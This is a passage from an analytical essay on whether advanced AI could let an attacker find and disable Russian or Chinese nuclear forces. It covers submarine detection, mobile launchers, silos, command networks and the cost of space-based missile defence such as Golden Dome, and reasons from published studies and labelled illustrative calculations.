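Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes, and that neither kind of work can easily replace the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect can be. Let *x* be the amount of AI-assisted work and *h* the amount of human checking, both equal to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight (an invented assumption). With the degree of substitution that the researchers estimate, output is

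(½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *x* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%, unless people also did more checking or AI took over some of the checking.

Review is a similar bottleneck in military targeting, but it is easier to cut short. A company that skips its reviews will soon find out if its software does not run, whereas a commander who shortens the review of each target can order more strikes the same day and may learn much later, or never, that some hit the wrong place. A high number of strikes is therefore weaker evidence of useful output than a high number of software releases.

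Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, and they could not measure the software's quality directly. Government offices also have bottlenecks such as legal deadlines, signatures and appeals. The federal inventories count the AI uses that agencies report, but don't measure how much those uses help. The Pentagon official who reported doing four hours of work in 20 minutes with Claude may well be right about that task, but the agency gains only if someone uses the saved time or gets a decision sooner.

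A convincing pilot would give the tools to a random half of an office's teams and compare how many cases each half completed, how long applicants waited and how many decisions were overturned on appeal. Counting log-ins or asking staff how much time they think they save is cheaper, but gives much weaker evidence of whether the public got a better service.

### Why Iran says little about a nuclear rival

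Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the United States could miss some targets without risking a nuclear response. If, hypothetically, 1% of the 13,000 strikes had failed, 130 targets would have survived, and US forces could have tried again the next day. An attacker trying to disarm Russia or China would have no second chance, because even one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The attacker would also have only minutes or hours, compared with weeks in the Iran campaign, because the other side might launch its missiles on warning of the attack.

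Attacks on the first day of the war targeted Iran's leaders, including Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, as well as its weapons. But the state survived under his son and kept fighting. A nuclear power that had planned for its leader's death might retaliate.

Iran's continued attacks suggest that hitting thousands of targets quickly does not reliably take away even a much weaker enemy's ability to strike back. Iran's case is only loosely comparable with that of a nuclear power, however. Since the war began, Iran may have built or bought some of the weapons it is now using, and it can do damage with cheap ones, whereas a nuclear power depends on a smaller number of submarines, launchers and silos that an attacker could at least try to count.

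The war also tested the AI of early 2026. Aschenbrenner and Pimpale base their forecasts on much more capable systems, and on sensors and interceptors that nobody has built. The campaign does not directly support their forecasts, but its disappointing outcome does not refute them either.

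## Could AI find and disable every retaliatory weapon?

To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos within the same few minutes or hours, or stop the surviving forces from receiving a launch order. AI would probably help most against mobile launchers, because intelligence agencies already collect more images than people can examine. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, because water hides most traces of them from sensors. AI adds little against silos, because their locations are already known. AI's effect on nuclear command and control is the hardest to predict, because the networks are secret.

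### Why submarines are hard to find

American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as a sign of how poorly even submarines can detect one another. He concludes that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for 20 years and beyond.

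The main hope is that AI could combine weak clues to a submarine's location. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that software might merge sonar with magnetic readings, satellite radar, intercepted messages and reports from underwater drones. But according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), besides detecting a submarine, a navy has to keep sensors where it is likely to be, share their data quickly, direct the search and be confident that the contact is a missile submarine.

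False alarms make all of this harder. Software that searches a large area of ocean classifies thousands or millions of faint signals an hour as either submarines or noise. Suppose, with invented figures, that it classifies a million signals an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 10,000. It would produce 100 false contacts an hour in a search for perhaps five submarines. Less sensitive software would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real submarines.

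Next, the software has to join contacts into tracks, and false contacts can form convincing false tracks. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense. The threshold varies by system, and AI might raise it by telling signals from noise more accurately, but AI cannot recover information the sensors never picked up.

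Stefanick finds a different weakness in each of the main sensors:

| Sensor | What it picks up | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Sound from the submarine | Submarines are getting quieter and the oceans noisier |
| Active sonar | Echoes of sound pulses | The pulses reveal the searcher from much farther away than they reveal a submarine |
| Magnetic sensors | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | The range is about 1 km, or 6 km on some claims for quantum sensors |
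| Satellite radar | Disturbances on the sea surface | No available evidence shows that it can reliably track deep, slow submarines |
| Satellite lidar | Reflections of laser light from below the surface | Clouds block it, the signal fades with depth, and decoys can fool it |

Better sensors do not always help much. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of the distance, so detecting it from six times as far away requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Such a sensor would also be easier to fool with decoys. Clouds can block lidar, and they cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait on average. Even a short gap in coverage can be enough to lose track of a submarine.

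*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Of the technologies Eli Sanchez examined, only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and the gains so far are "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. In a talk on this work, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he based his assessment of AI on the unclassified literature, so a navy with a better secret method could prove him wrong.

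Ocean warming may also be making submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how warming affects underwater sound in the North Atlantic and the Western Pacific, and found that the distance at which sonar can detect a submarine is shrinking in most areas.

### How long a search would take

Stefanick works through a search of Russian or Chinese home waters on assumptions that strongly favour the United States. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than India. Each has its own zone, the US Navy knows the boundaries, and two American attack submarines search each zone at 10 km an hour. The attack submarines detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

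If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they move, they can slip into water that the searchers have already covered. The chance of finding any one of them after *t* days is then roughly

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the 63 days needed to cover the whole zone once. After 180 days, the searchers would have about a 95% chance of having found any given submarine and a 77% chance of having found all five. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five would be only about 10%.

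AI could shorten the search by extending sonar's range. Doubling the range would halve *T* to about 32 days. But to have a 99% chance of finding all five submarines within a day, the searchers would have to cover water nearly 400 times as fast as Stefanick assumes. American submarines patrol zones about ten times larger, so finding them would take about ten times as long.

An attacker could avoid the search by following each submarine from port. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the navy would have to do this with every Chinese missile submarine on patrol, because it could not be confident of finding them once a crisis began. That would take a large share of the fleet. Stefanick's example uses ten attack submarines against each country, or 20 of the roughly 50 the United States has.

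Following a submarine near its home port is also dangerous for the pursuer. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters called bastions, where they can use aircraft, mines and seabed sensors against intruders. Each side is therefore searching for the other. If, hypothetically, the defender's sensors detected intruders three times as often as intruders detected missile submarines, the defender would have a 75% chance of making the first detection. A missile submarine can also lead a pursuer past friendly sensors.

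### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

Long and Green's history shows that, for part of the Cold War, Soviet missile submarines did not stay hidden. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

Several things gave the US Navy its advantage, and better software would not restore all of them. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviet navy was slow to change its designs and tactics, as Winter-Levy acknowledges. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985, almost twice as many as in 2022. An American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. The newer Russian ballistic-missile submarines are only slightly noisier,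 according to US naval intelligence. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage over Russia or gain a similar one over China.

The evidence on China is less clear. In 2009 US naval intelligence judged China's missile submarines easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while some Chinese sources claimed they were about as quiet as an American Los Angeles-class boat. China has been improving its designs, but Sanchez's reassuring conclusion covers only forces that are already able to survive. It therefore applies most clearly to American submarines, but an American AI lead would threaten Chinese and Russian ones.

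### Cheap drones and new discoveries

Pimpale is more optimistic about an attacker's chances, because he expects AI to make hardware such as submarine-following drones much cheaper. Stefanick expects a network of such drones to be expensive and only marginally effective. The number of drones needed depends mainly on how far they can communicate without giving themselves away. Stefanick's calculations assume 10 km, though he doubts that drones could communicate covertly over that distance. A square grid with 10 km between neighbouring drones would need 30,000 of them to cover 3 million square kilometres. At a hypothetical price of $1 million each, they would cost $30 billion, which a superpower could afford even without AI. If a covert signal carried only 1 km, the grid would need 3 million drones and cost $3 trillion.

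A large fall in drone prices could therefore make a big difference, as Pimpale argues. But the drones would have to survive in hostile waters, and many have too little endurance to follow a nuclear-powered submarine for long. Cheap drones would also help the defender. Near its own coast, it could recharge and repair them easily and let them communicate openly.

AI might also discover a method that neither Pimpale nor Stefanick has considered. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written for the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, lists identifying underwater vehicles among the problems that AI agents could tackle by testing huge numbers of ideas. This approach works where checking an answer takes little effort.

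They also give a reason to distrust long forecasts. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predicting the most complex protein structures as accurately as Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold would have taken until the 2070s. AlphaFold reached that accuracy within a few years. A 20-year forecast about submarines could fail in the same way.

But protein researchers had a large public collection of known structures to train on and test against. A navy's recordings of foreign submarines are far less complete, so an idea that works on the recordings may fail at sea. The Los Alamos paper reports no known AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but notes that any country that made one would try to keep it secret.

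Some forecasts are much bolder. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target's signature. Stefanick and Sanchez make the better case, because they examine what each sensor can detect. Their conclusions are least secure for China's noisier submarines and in the event of a surprise discovery.

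### Mobile launchers

Image recognition suits the search for mobile launchers much better. A launcher is a large truck with a known shape, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a developer can find plenty of photographs to train on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could reduce the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. The attacker would then need far fewer warheads, because in most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be.

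The area where a mobile launcher could be grows quickly after each sighting. On open ground, it increases with the square of the distance the launcher could have driven since then. Doubling how often satellites pass cuts the area to a quarter, but doubling the launcher's speed quadruples it. Roads restrict where a heavy truck can go, so the real effect is smaller, but driving faster can still offset a better satellite network.

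The software also has to tell launchers from ordinary trucks. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million large trucks, and the software mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher. Even if it recognises every real launcher, it will list 1,000 false targets alongside the 100 real ones. An attacker could use other intelligence to rule out many of the false targets, but the defender can add decoys designed to pass the same checks.

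The best public analysis of this contest is *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, by Thomas MacDonald, then at the Carnegie Endowment. MacDonald considers how an attacker might combine several kinds of remote sensing, including radar satellites. He concludes that a country can easily make its launchers survivable today with simple changes in how it operates them. Technical countermeasures, some already in use, could keep them survivable into the near future.

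Crews can hide launchers under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and move them in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. Cloud blocks ordinary cameras but not radar, so a defender facing radar satellites would also need decoys and physical cover. In a war, the defender might also attack the satellites, though doing so in peacetime would be very provocative. Lalwani mentioned several of these measures to 80,000 Hours.

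Other analysts are more worried. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the growing ability of major powers to destroy moving targets, and *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that both mobile missiles and submarines may become vulnerable. This is compatible with MacDonald's view, which shows that countermeasures can protect a country's launchers. A country that neglects those countermeasures, or practises them too rarely, could still lose most of its launchers.

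### Silos and launch on warning

Concrete and steel protect missile silos. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that much more accurate weapons have undercut this protection, just as better remote sensing has undercut concealment. They attribute both changes to the computer revolution, so the problem began long before frontier AI. Silo positions are already known, so AI is not needed to find them, but it might improve guidance further or make accurate missiles cheaper.

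A country that launches on warning may have fired its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, in which case even accurate warheads would hit empty silos. An attack on hundreds of silos would also require a great many missiles and be hard to hide, so it would give the rest of the force some warning even if the attacker could reliably destroy the silos.

Pimpale suggests that an attacker could fire from close range, attack the other side's leaders or interfere with their warning systems, to leave them too little time to respond. Each method adds another way for the attack to fail. A government that receives confusing data may hesitate, as the attacker hopes, or it may assume the worst and launch.

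### Nuclear command and control

An attacker might try to block the launch order instead of disabling the weapons. US nuclear command and control includes more than 150 systems, such as warning satellites, radars, command posts and several kinds of communications. The Air Force owns over 100 of them, according to Shanahan. Many do similar jobs in different ways, so losing one would not necessarily disable the others.

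AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts or target airborne ones. It would do little against the deepest bunkers, because the main problem is destroying them rather than finding them. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

Killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation either. Under arrangements such as Britain's sealed letters and Russia's Perimeter system, an attack that cuts all contact with the capital could itself trigger retaliation.

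Cyber operations are the most uncertain path. Winter-Levy thinks nuclear networks almost certainly contain vulnerabilities, and an attacker might use them to disable warning systems or delay orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the United States is replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems. The digital systems can be faster and more resilient, but they bring new weaknesses in software, supply chains and electronic signals.

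A cyber attacker would face some of the best-protected networks in the world. It would probably need continuous access, perhaps for months, and each day would raise the risk of discovery. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear network might think a first strike was about to begin. It could then send its submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, which would ruin the rest of the attack.

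A country could also create weaknesses by adding AI to its own systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, with a person involved in every action critical to a nuclear launch. Congress has stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Shanahan worries more about AI in ordinary intelligence systems, because leaders may not know that it has shaped what they see. An attacker who corrupted that information might mislead a president without breaching the launch network.

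### What AI's skill at finding software flaws implies

By 2026 AI models were good enough at finding software flaws for the NSA to use Anthropic's Mythos in its cyber work. Such a model can examine far more code than a human team, so it is less safe to assume that flaws in widely used software will stay undiscovered. Nuclear systems that use the same commercial components could contain some of these flaws.

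Breaking into an isolated military network is a different task, because a model works best when it can read the code or test a running copy, and an attacker may have neither for a secret system. The attacker also needs a way in. Isolation is never perfect, because people have to maintain and update the equipment. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian centrifuges whose controls were not connected to the internet. But that operation required specific knowledge of the target as well as flaws in its software, and a better model would not automatically provide it.

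One flaw may be enough to steal a company's files, but to prevent retaliation an attacker would have to block every route by which an order could reach the surviving weapons, including any that use old radio equipment or no computers. If several routes depend on the same software or supplier, an attacker could disable them all through one flaw. A defender therefore gains more from different systems than from many copies of one.

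Defenders have flaw-finding models too, and some advantages over attackers in using them. They can give a model the full source code and let it test the real equipment without hiding. Russia and China could do this with open models run on their own computers, even if those models are some months behind the best American ones. Fixing the flaws may be harder than finding them. Engineers cannot casually update a system that must never fail or launch by mistake, so a known flaw might remain for a long time.

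No public evidence shows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. That uncertainty gives nuclear powers good reason to check their networks now, but it would be a poor basis for a first strike.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale considers an attack "out of the blue" the most technically feasible kind. In peacetime, most of a country's nuclear weapons are in known places: silos, submarine ports, bomber bases and the garrisons where mobile launchers sit. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea and destroy everything else before the victim could launch.

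This removes much of the protection that MacDonald describes, because netting and decoys on distant roads do not help a launcher that is still in its garage. A government could respond by keeping more submarines on patrol and some launchers always moving. Neither step needs advanced AI, but both cost money, and driving nuclear missiles around in peacetime increases the risk of an accident.

The attacker would also have to prepare without alarming its target. It might need to follow every submarine on patrol for weeks, close to a hostile coast, while positioning its own forces for a sudden strike. If the defender detected even one or two of the pursuers, it could raise its alert level and send out more submarines and launchers, which would give the attacker a much larger search.

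Pimpale expects even a well-executed attack to miss some weapons. He writes that missile defence is "what makes the whole scheme viable", because the attacker would have to intercept whatever survived.

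## Could AI make defence against nuclear missiles work?

Nobody could rely on today's defences to stop the missiles from even one surviving submarine. AI might help by telling warheads from decoys, speeding up the response to a launch and making interceptors cheaper. Even Pimpale thinks a defence against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal will probably remain implausible. He instead considers a defence that only has to stop the few dozen missiles left after a first strike.

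### Where a defender can hit a missile

A long-range missile passes through three phases, and the defender faces a different problem in each. The times below come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025). The midcourse time is for a flight from North Korea to the continental United States.

| Phase | Length | What helps the defender | What makes it hard |
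|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 3–5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and the warheads and decoys are still on board | The interceptor must already be close to the launch site |
| Midcourse: the warheads coast through space | 20–30 minutes | There is time for several shots, and one base can protect a large area | Decoys travel alongside the warheads |
| Terminal: the warheads re-enter the atmosphere | Under a minute | Air slows light decoys much more than heavy warheads | Each battery protects only a small area |

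A hit in the boost phase is the most valuable, because it can stop all of a missile's warheads at once, and a large missile may carry ten or more. But a warhead can survive the loss of its booster, fall short of its target and explode in a country along the flight path.

The United States tried to solve the problem of terminal defence in the 1960s with a system called Nike-X. Its Sprint interceptors reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds, but a large city might have needed several batteries of them. The cost of covering the whole country was one reason the government scaled the plan back.

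### Forty-four interceptors

The present American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. By Pimpale's figures, each has about a 55% chance of destroying a warhead. If failures are independent, firing four at the same warhead gives a success rate of

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.96

Firing four interceptors at each warhead would use up the stock after 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be only about 63%. One surviving submarine could launch many more than 11. Interceptor failures are also unlikely to be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool three others with the same sensors.

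The American Physical Society has a similarly low opinion of existing defences. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, and no system has proved effective against a realistic attack by long-range missiles. The society's study group considered what it would take to stop a single North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession. It judged that American capabilities were low and likely to stay low for 15 years. It did not consider Russia and China, whose larger and more sophisticated forces would be even harder to stop.

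Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who helped lead the study, have also argued publicly against Golden Dome. But even Pimpale, who is far more hopeful about future defences, calls current ones "grossly inadequate". They disagree mainly about the 15-year forecast, which could be wrong if AI speeds up engineering as much as he expects.

Pimpale's simplest proposal is to build many more ground-based interceptors. One now costs about $70 million, and he thinks AI and better management could cut that to about $3 million. Its silo costs another $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. The combined cost would therefore fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. He suggests housing interceptors together in batteries to spread the construction cost.

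Pimpale also wants each interceptor to carry many kill vehicles, the small craft that separate from the rocket and ram a warhead. The planned successor to today's interceptor is supposed to carry more than one. It passed two tests in the summer of 2026 after an 18-month delay over its motor, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026). Pimpale thinks it highly likely that the United States could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads not counting decoys, if it had hundreds of interceptors with tens of kill vehicles on each.

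### Telling warheads from decoys

Space has no air to slow things down, so a light balloon released beside a heavy warhead stays beside it. The defender also sees discarded rocket parts and scraps of insulation. An attacker can make decoys look like warheads, or disguise a warhead as a decoy.

Sorting these objects looks like a good task for AI, which could combine radar and infrared data on how each object tumbles, warms and cools. In an invented example, an attacker releases 10 warheads and 90 decoys. Firing four kill vehicles at each object would take 400. If software judged each object correctly 95% of the time, it would pick out an average of 14 targets, including four or five decoys. The defender would then need only about 56 kill vehicles.

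That is a sevenfold saving, but the chance that the software would recognise all ten warheads is only about 60%, if its mistakes are independent. The defender could set the software to treat any doubtful object as a warhead, which would catch more warheads but use up more kill vehicles on balloons.

A defender also could not know a figure like 95% in advance. Software learns to classify objects from labelled examples, and nobody has recordings of a real Russian or Chinese attack. The United States can watch foreign missile tests, but the country running a test chooses what the missile releases and can save its best decoys for a war. American engineers can fly their own decoys or simulate foreign ones, but software trained that way may become very good at recognising only the kinds of decoy those engineers thought of. A rival could also use its own AI to design decoys to fool the kinds of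 classifier the United States is most likely to use.

If a warhead and a decoy give the sensors the same signal, no software can separate them. A better approach may be to disturb the objects and see how they react. Pimpale favours using lasers. A short pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push a light decoy off course but barely move a warhead. This test relies on mass, which is hard to fake without making the decoy as heavy as a warhead, and it needs no library of enemy decoys. American researchers studied the idea in the 1980s under the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, but no such weapon went into production.

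Solid-state lasers have improved a lot since then. In 2023, Lockheed Martin built one with a continuous output of 300 kilowatts. AI could speed up further development, and engineers could do much of the testing on the ground. The defender would still have to put the lasers within range of the warheads and build enough interceptors to hit the targets the lasers identified.

### How many interceptors in orbit

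Golden Dome's space-based interceptors are meant to hit missiles in their boost phase, which avoids most of the decoy problem. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth to intercept a given launch.

For the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how many a defender would need. They adapted a method that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990 to argue in favour of such a system. It comes down to

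*N* = 4*nR*² sin *L* / (*vt* + *r*)²

*N* is the number of interceptors in orbit and *n* the number of missiles fired together. *R* is the Earth's radius, *L* the highest latitude the satellites must cover, and *v* the interceptor's speed. The time available, *t*, is how long the missile burns, plus any time allowed for releasing its warheads, minus the defender's reaction time. *r* is the radius of the launch area.

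The formula compares two areas. The part of the Earth between latitudes *L* north and *L* south has an area of 4π*R*² sin *L*. An interceptor can reach a missile in time from roughly anywhere inside a circle of area π(*vt* + *r*)². Dividing the first area by the second gives the number of satellites needed to keep one within reach of a missile, and multiplying by *n* gives the number needed to have one for each of *n* missiles.

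China's densest silo field, near Hami, has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 km, at a latitude of 42.45°. Lair and colleagues assume that its missiles burn for 190 seconds. With interceptors that fly at 4 km a second and a reaction time of 30 seconds, the formula gives

4 × 110 × 6,378² × 0.675 / (4 × 160 + 25)² ≈ 27,300

Their own table has 27,319. The formula also reproduces their results for other targets to within a couple of interceptors:

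| Target | Missiles | Time before it is too late | 45 s reaction | 30 s reaction | 15 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silo field | 110 | 190 s | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 |
| Russian field of heavy Sarmat missiles | 34 | 345 s | 2,906 | 2,646 | 2,420 |
| North Korean base with hypothetical fast-burning missiles | 4 | 100 s | 9,141 | 5,646 | 3,830 |

For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network in existence, has about 10,500 satellites.

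The Russian figures look low because they allow an interceptor to arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when most of the warheads may already be on their way. Requiring a hit before the engines stop would roughly double the number, to about 5,500 with a 30-second reaction time.

All these numbers are optimistic for the defender. They are based on interceptors that reach full speed instantly and never miss. Firing two interceptors at each missile would double the numbers. They also cover only one launch area at a time. If neighbouring fields launched together, the defender would need some of the same interceptors for each.

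### What a faster reaction would save

AI could help most clearly by shortening the defence's reaction time. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against the Chinese missile field by 30%, from about 33,000 to 23,000. At the prices Lair and colleagues use, that would save $43 billion at the start and nearly $9 billion a year afterwards.

Only part of the 45 seconds is spent on analysis. In a 2003 study, the American Physical Society estimated that a solid-fuel missile takes about 30 seconds to climb above typical cloud, where satellites can see it. Working out what it is and where it is heading takes another 15 seconds. Software could plausibly remove most of that second part, which would reduce the number of interceptors needed to about 27,000. Cutting the total to 15 seconds would also require better sensors. Even if the defender reacted at the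 instant of launch, it would still need about 19,600 interceptors according to the formula, because they take time to reach the missile.

A 15-second reaction would also leave no time for a person to decide whether to fire. An automatic system might fire at a peaceful space launch, or at cheap rockets launched by a rival to make it waste interceptors. Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce", but he has given few details, so outsiders cannot tell what reaction time he expects.

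Faster interceptors would help more than faster decisions. Defending against the Chinese field requires about 12,500 interceptors at 6 km a second and 7,100 at 8 km a second. But an interceptor needs much more propellant to go faster, so the complete satellite grows from 715 kg at 4 km a second to 1,835 kg at 6 and 5,420 kg at 8. AI cannot change the physics behind this, but it might help engineers design a lighter kill vehicle, which would shrink the rocket roughly in proportion.

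### Why the cost estimates differ a hundredfold

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for US lawmakers, estimated in May 2026 that a national missile defence like the one Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for around 60% of that. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the estimate assumes 7,800 interceptors at $22 million each, enough to fire two at each of ten missiles launched together.

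Pimpale thinks that a country could put 100,000 interceptors into orbit for about $20 billion. That is nearly 13 times as many for about an eighth of the price of CBO's first set. Lair and colleagues fall in between:

| | CBO | Lair and colleagues (4 km/s) | Pimpale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building one interceptor | About $21 million or more | $1.3 million | $0.1 million |
| Mass | Not given | 715 kg | 1,000 kg |
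| Launch price per kg | $500 | About $4,200 | $100 |
| Launching one interceptor | Up to about $1 million | $3.0 million | $0.1 million |
| Total for each | $22 million | $4.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Replacement every five years | Included in the 20-year total | Listed separately | Left out |

At these prices, deploying the roughly 27,000 interceptors for the Chinese field would cost about $600 billion, $118 billion or $5.5 billion.

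**Replacement.** Thin air in low orbit drags satellites down, so each lasts about five years and a 20-year defence needs four full sets. This would raise Pimpale's $20 billion to about $80 billion, still cheap by comparison. His system would also need 20,000 replacement interceptors a year, or 55 a day. AI can do little about drag. Refuelling in orbit might extend a satellite's life, but Lair and colleagues doubt that it makes sense for thousands of interchangeable satellites.

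**Launch.** The price of reaching orbit has already fallen without much help from AI. The studies behind an earlier CBO estimate assumed about $22,000 per kilogram ($10,000 per pound), according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). CBO's $500 per kilogram relies on new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship. Lair and colleagues use the commercial price of Falcon 9 because they expect SpaceX to reserve Starship largely for its own satellites and data centres. At $500 per kilogram, their bill for the Chinese field would fall from $118 billion to about $45 billion. In CBO's estimate, launch is less than 5% of the cost, so free launch would hardly change the total.

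**Hardware.** Nearly all of the gap between the CBO's estimate and Pimpale's comes from the cost of building the interceptors, so this is the cost AI would have to cut. Pimpale starts from a government estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, the late-1980s plan, of $0.9–1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. He assumes that mass production and AI would reduce this to $50,000–200,000.

Pimpale's starting point is doubtful, because nobody ever produced Brilliant Pebbles, and its designers expected each interceptor to weigh about 45 kg, whereas his weighs a tonne. Much of that is propellant, which is cheap, but carrying more propellant requires larger tanks and engines. His figure of $100,000 per interceptor works out at $100 per kilogram, for a spacecraft that has infrared sensors and can hit an accelerating missile. The kill vehicle on today's ground-based interceptor costs about $60 million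 in current prices, although the United States has made very few of them. Lair and colleagues call their figure of $1.3 million, also based on Brilliant Pebbles, the "extreme low end".

Guetlein rejects the high estimates. He told Congress that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). It is reasonable to object to pricing a mass-produced satellite like a handmade one, and Starlink shows that a company can build satellites by the thousand. But the administration has not published the design or number of its interceptors, so outsiders cannot check its own estimate. That estimate rose from $175 billion to $185 billion and is "widely viewed as far too low", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors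 Biggest Cost* (2026).

Industry estimates are also lower than CBO's. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton proposed 2,000 interceptors for about $25 billion, or about $12 million each including development. Each would weigh 40–80 kg, which the physicist David Wright considers far too light. Lair and colleagues base their much heavier satellites on his calculations.

Pimpale predicts elsewhere that the cost of military hardware will fall tenfold. That would bring CBO's interceptor down to about $3 million including launch, still about 15 times the price of his. To get from CBO's price to his, AI and mass production would have to cut the cost of building each interceptor by a factor of about 200. AI could take over much of the design, software and paperwork. It is less clear how much it would save on sensors, materials and assembly, and Pimpale considers mass production the largest technical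 uncertainty.

### Catching one submarine's missiles

An attacker that had already destroyed most of a rival's weapons would need to stop fewer than 110 missiles from one place. Pimpale thinks the most likely survivor is a submarine with 10 to 20 missiles. He assumes for the sake of argument that covering a single launch takes 10,000 orbiting interceptors, so covering ten from the same spot would take 100,000.

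The formula gives a much smaller number. Suppose that 20 missiles leave one submarine at the same moment and burn for 186 seconds, as Russia's land-based Topol does. The submarine could be anywhere, so the satellites must cover the whole globe and sin *L* is 1. With two interceptors for each missile, a speed of 4 km a second and a 30-second reaction, the number is

4 × 40 × 6,378² / (4 × 156)² ≈ 16,700

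This probably overstates the need, since a submarine fires about one missile a minute and new satellites would come within reach between launches. The first set would cost about $3 billion at Pimpale's price, $72 billion at Lair and colleagues' and $370 billion at CBO's. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford $72 billion over several years even without AI. Cost is therefore less of an obstacle to this limited defence than it would seem from the totals for Golden Dome.

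Reliability could be a bigger problem. If each interceptor had a 90% chance of a hit (an invented figure) and misses were independent, two shots would stop a given missile 99% of the time. The chance of stopping all 20 missiles would be about 82%. A missile that got through might release eight warheads and many decoys, and the ground-based interceptors would have to find and hit every warhead.

A constellation large enough to defend against one submarine could also defend against a second in a different ocean, because different satellites would be near each. If the two submarines were side by side, the constellation would have to be twice as large. Pimpale notes that a rival might bunch its submarines together for this reason, although that would make them easier to find.

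### What a rival could do about it

A rival would have years to prepare, and its most effective response may be to build missiles that burn their fuel faster. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only 5% heavier. A report to a US government panel in the 1980s reportedly estimated that a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than a fifth.

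The formula shows how much this would change for the Chinese field, at 4 km a second:

| Burn time | Interceptors with a 30 s reaction | Interceptors with a 15 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 190 s | 27,300 | 23,000 |
| 100 s | 130,000 | 91,000 |
| 60 s | 575,000 | 287,000 |

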